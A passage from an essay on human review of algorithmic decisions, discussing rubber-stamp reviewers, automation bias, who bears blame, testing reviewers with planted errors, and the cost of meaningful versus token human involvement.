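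The 2025 paper also recognises that people may sometimes have good reasons to demand AI, for instance if it diagnoses illness better than doctors or pays benefits sooner. An opt-out can accommodate both this demand and the demand for a human. Shany recommends developing informal international standards first, which would leave time to find out which forms of the right help people.

### Do reviewers notice the machine's mistakes?

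*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Some merely restrict solely automated decisions, while the strictest require the human's contribution to be meaningful. Green concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably do anything these policies expect of them, even though policymakers often assume that a human reviewer will protect people from a bad algorithm.

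Other evidence fits this conclusion. *Unequal Uncertainty* cites many studies in which people followed a model's recommendation even when it was wrong. Showing them an explanation made them more likely to accept the recommendation whether or not it was correct. People also sometimes ignore good advice, so telling reviewers to be more sceptical might replace one kind of mistake with another.

Green argues that human oversight can even make matters worse. A legislature that would have banned an unreliable risk score may allow it because an official will check each result, even if the official can't tell good scores from bad ones. Green would instead require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and to win public approval before using it. Like Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision, this proposal focuses on the system rather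 than the individual case.

Much of this evidence concerns whether reviewers improve decisions, but it is also a problem for people who want a human judge because they think only a person can condemn wrongdoing, not because they expect judges to catch a machine's mistakes. If judges tend to adopt the machine's answer, a defendant who appears before a human judge may still not get a person's judgment of what he deserves.

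Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, objects that lawmakers insist on human involvement most when the stakes are highest, despite significant evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields such as health care and transport. This is a fair criticism if the aim is to prevent harm. An insulin pump can kill a patient by miscalculating a dose, but it would be absurd to have a nurse approve each dose for the sake of his dignity. A criminal sentence also has high stakes, but the case for a human judge rests on the blame the sentence expresses. Laws that use the stakes alone to decide where humans are needed will therefore often require them in the wrong places.

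### Blame without control

Reviewers can also be blamed for decisions they hardly influenced. Suppose a benefits agency gives each reviewer 90 seconds per file and questions anyone who overturns more than two percent of the machine's refusals. A reviewer approves the refusal of a woman who was entitled to help, and when a newspaper reports the case, the agency says that a staff member made the final decision. This is true, but the agency had made it very hard for the reviewer to decide anything else.

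Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, argues that such reviewers get responsibility without power, and that the executives and engineers who run the system and design the review process should answer for the results because they have the power. Clyde also warns that companies can set up a review department to avoid the GDPR's protections, without seriously considering whether they should use the technology.

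Reviewers can also shift blame to the system. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* notes that officials may follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. The reviewer can then say that she followed the system, while the agency says that she was free not to. The refused woman wanted somebody to answer for the decision, and adding a reviewer has made it harder for her to find that person.

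The agency should answer for the time limit and the target, since it chose them. But a reviewer who had 40 minutes and full authority, and spent the time on her phone, is herself at fault for failing the claimant.

### Reading, hearing, deciding and answering

To satisfy the duty of consideration, a reviewer must both know the case and be able to change the result. Suppose a prisoner applies for early release and a model recommends keeping him in prison. The prison chaplain reads his whole file and listens to him for an hour, but has no say in the decision. The prisoner still has a complaint if nobody who could release him has considered his case. The governor could release him, but if she signs the refusal without opening the file, he has the same complaint.

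Whether the decision-maker must also hear the prisoner depends on what is in dispute. If the file says that he started a fight, he may be the only one who can explain that he was defending his cellmate. If the only question is whether he has served half his sentence, he may have nothing to add. A right to be heard matters most when the file could be incomplete or wrong. That is often hard to know in advance, which is a reason to offer a hearing even if many people decline it.

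Answering for a decision is easier to separate from other kinds of human involvement. A justice minister can defend the refusal in parliament, and resign over it, without having read the file. This may be enough for someone who mainly wants an institution to take responsibility. It is not enough when the decision condemns a person, and Susienka's idea of bearing the moral weight is most persuasive in such cases.

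In guidelines issued in 2018, European data protection authorities said that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture", that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and that she should consider all the relevant data. Taking this seriously would also mean giving her enough time, but that costs money, so it is probably what organisations would cut first.

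### Two reviewers

A caseworker who has approved each of the last 1,000 decisions made by an automated benefits system has not necessarily failed anyone. She may have read every file carefully and agreed with every result. Her review satisfies the claim only if she would have objected to a wrong result, much as a judge's reasons are genuine only if different facts could have changed the verdict.

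To test whether a caseworker is really judging the machine's decisions, an agency can slip in some files that contain known mistakes and see whether she finds them. Airports similarly add fake images of weapons to the X-ray pictures that their security staff examine. If the caseworker approves the planted files too, the people in the other files have not had a human decision, even if their letters say they have. This test is better than counting how often she overturns decisions, because she could overturn them at random to look diligent. Suppose the machine refuses 1,000 claims, 60 of them wrongly. If she overturned 100 of these refusals at random, we would expect her to correct 6 mistakes and create 94 new ones.

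A second caseworker decides each claim before she sees the machine's answer. Suppose she and the machine are each right about 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no claims, and their mistakes are unrelated. We would expect both to be wrong about 10 claims, and each to be wrong alone about another 90. She could then review the 180 claims on which they disagreed. If she settled three quarters of these correctly, 45 mistakes would remain among them, making 55 in total instead of the 100 that either would have made alone. If she did no better than a coin toss, the expected total would still be 100.

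She also considers each case before seeing the machine's answer, so her claimants get a person's independent consideration, which the first caseworker's claimants may not. She may still change her mind afterwards. If the machine's answer leads her to notice a payslip she had overlooked, the decision is as much hers as if a colleague had pointed it out. But if she always switches to the machine's answer, her first decision makes no difference to the outcome.

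The drawback is that she takes at least as long as a caseworker without a machine. Clyde notes that if there were enough staff to review every decision faithfully, there would be no need to automate. That is true if speed is the only reason to automate, but here the machine also improves accuracy. A court could reasonably spend that long on each prison sentence, but a company with 10,000 applications for 100 jobs could not do the same for each applicant.

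### When a nominal human is worse than none

A company that cannot afford real review may be tempted to provide the appearance of it. This nominal review has drawbacks that an openly automated decision would not have, although an employee who glances at a file may occasionally notice something outrageous. One conscientious person did discover the mistake in Catherine Taylor's background check.

Token human involvement can deprive people of legal protection. A woman refused by an automated system may lose her right to contest the decision because an employee clicked a button to approve it. The SCHUFA ruling and the British definition make it harder for organisations to avoid the rules this way, but to rely on them she would first have to find out how little the employee did.

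A letter saying that "our team has carefully reviewed your application" also misleads the applicant if a model scored it. She may conclude that a person weighed her two years of night shifts and thought little of them. She might then give up or wonder what is wrong with her, when she should be asking whether the form let her mention night shifts. An honest letter would say that a model scored her application and explain how she could add to it. Experiments on courts found that even minimal human scrutiny makes a process seem fairer, so organisations have an incentive to send the misleading letter.

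An agency that pays reviewers to spend one minute on each of 20,000 automated refusals could do more good by spending the same money on fewer, longer reviews. Those 20,000 minutes would give 500 people a 40-minute review by someone who reads the file, talks to them and can change the result. The agency could reserve 400 of these reviews for people who contest their refusals and use the other 100 for a random sample, to learn about mistakes nobody complained of. Most of the 20,000 people would get no human review, and the agency would have to tell them so. Their refusals would be no more automatic than they were with one-minute reviews, but they would know whom to ask if they wanted a person to look at their case.
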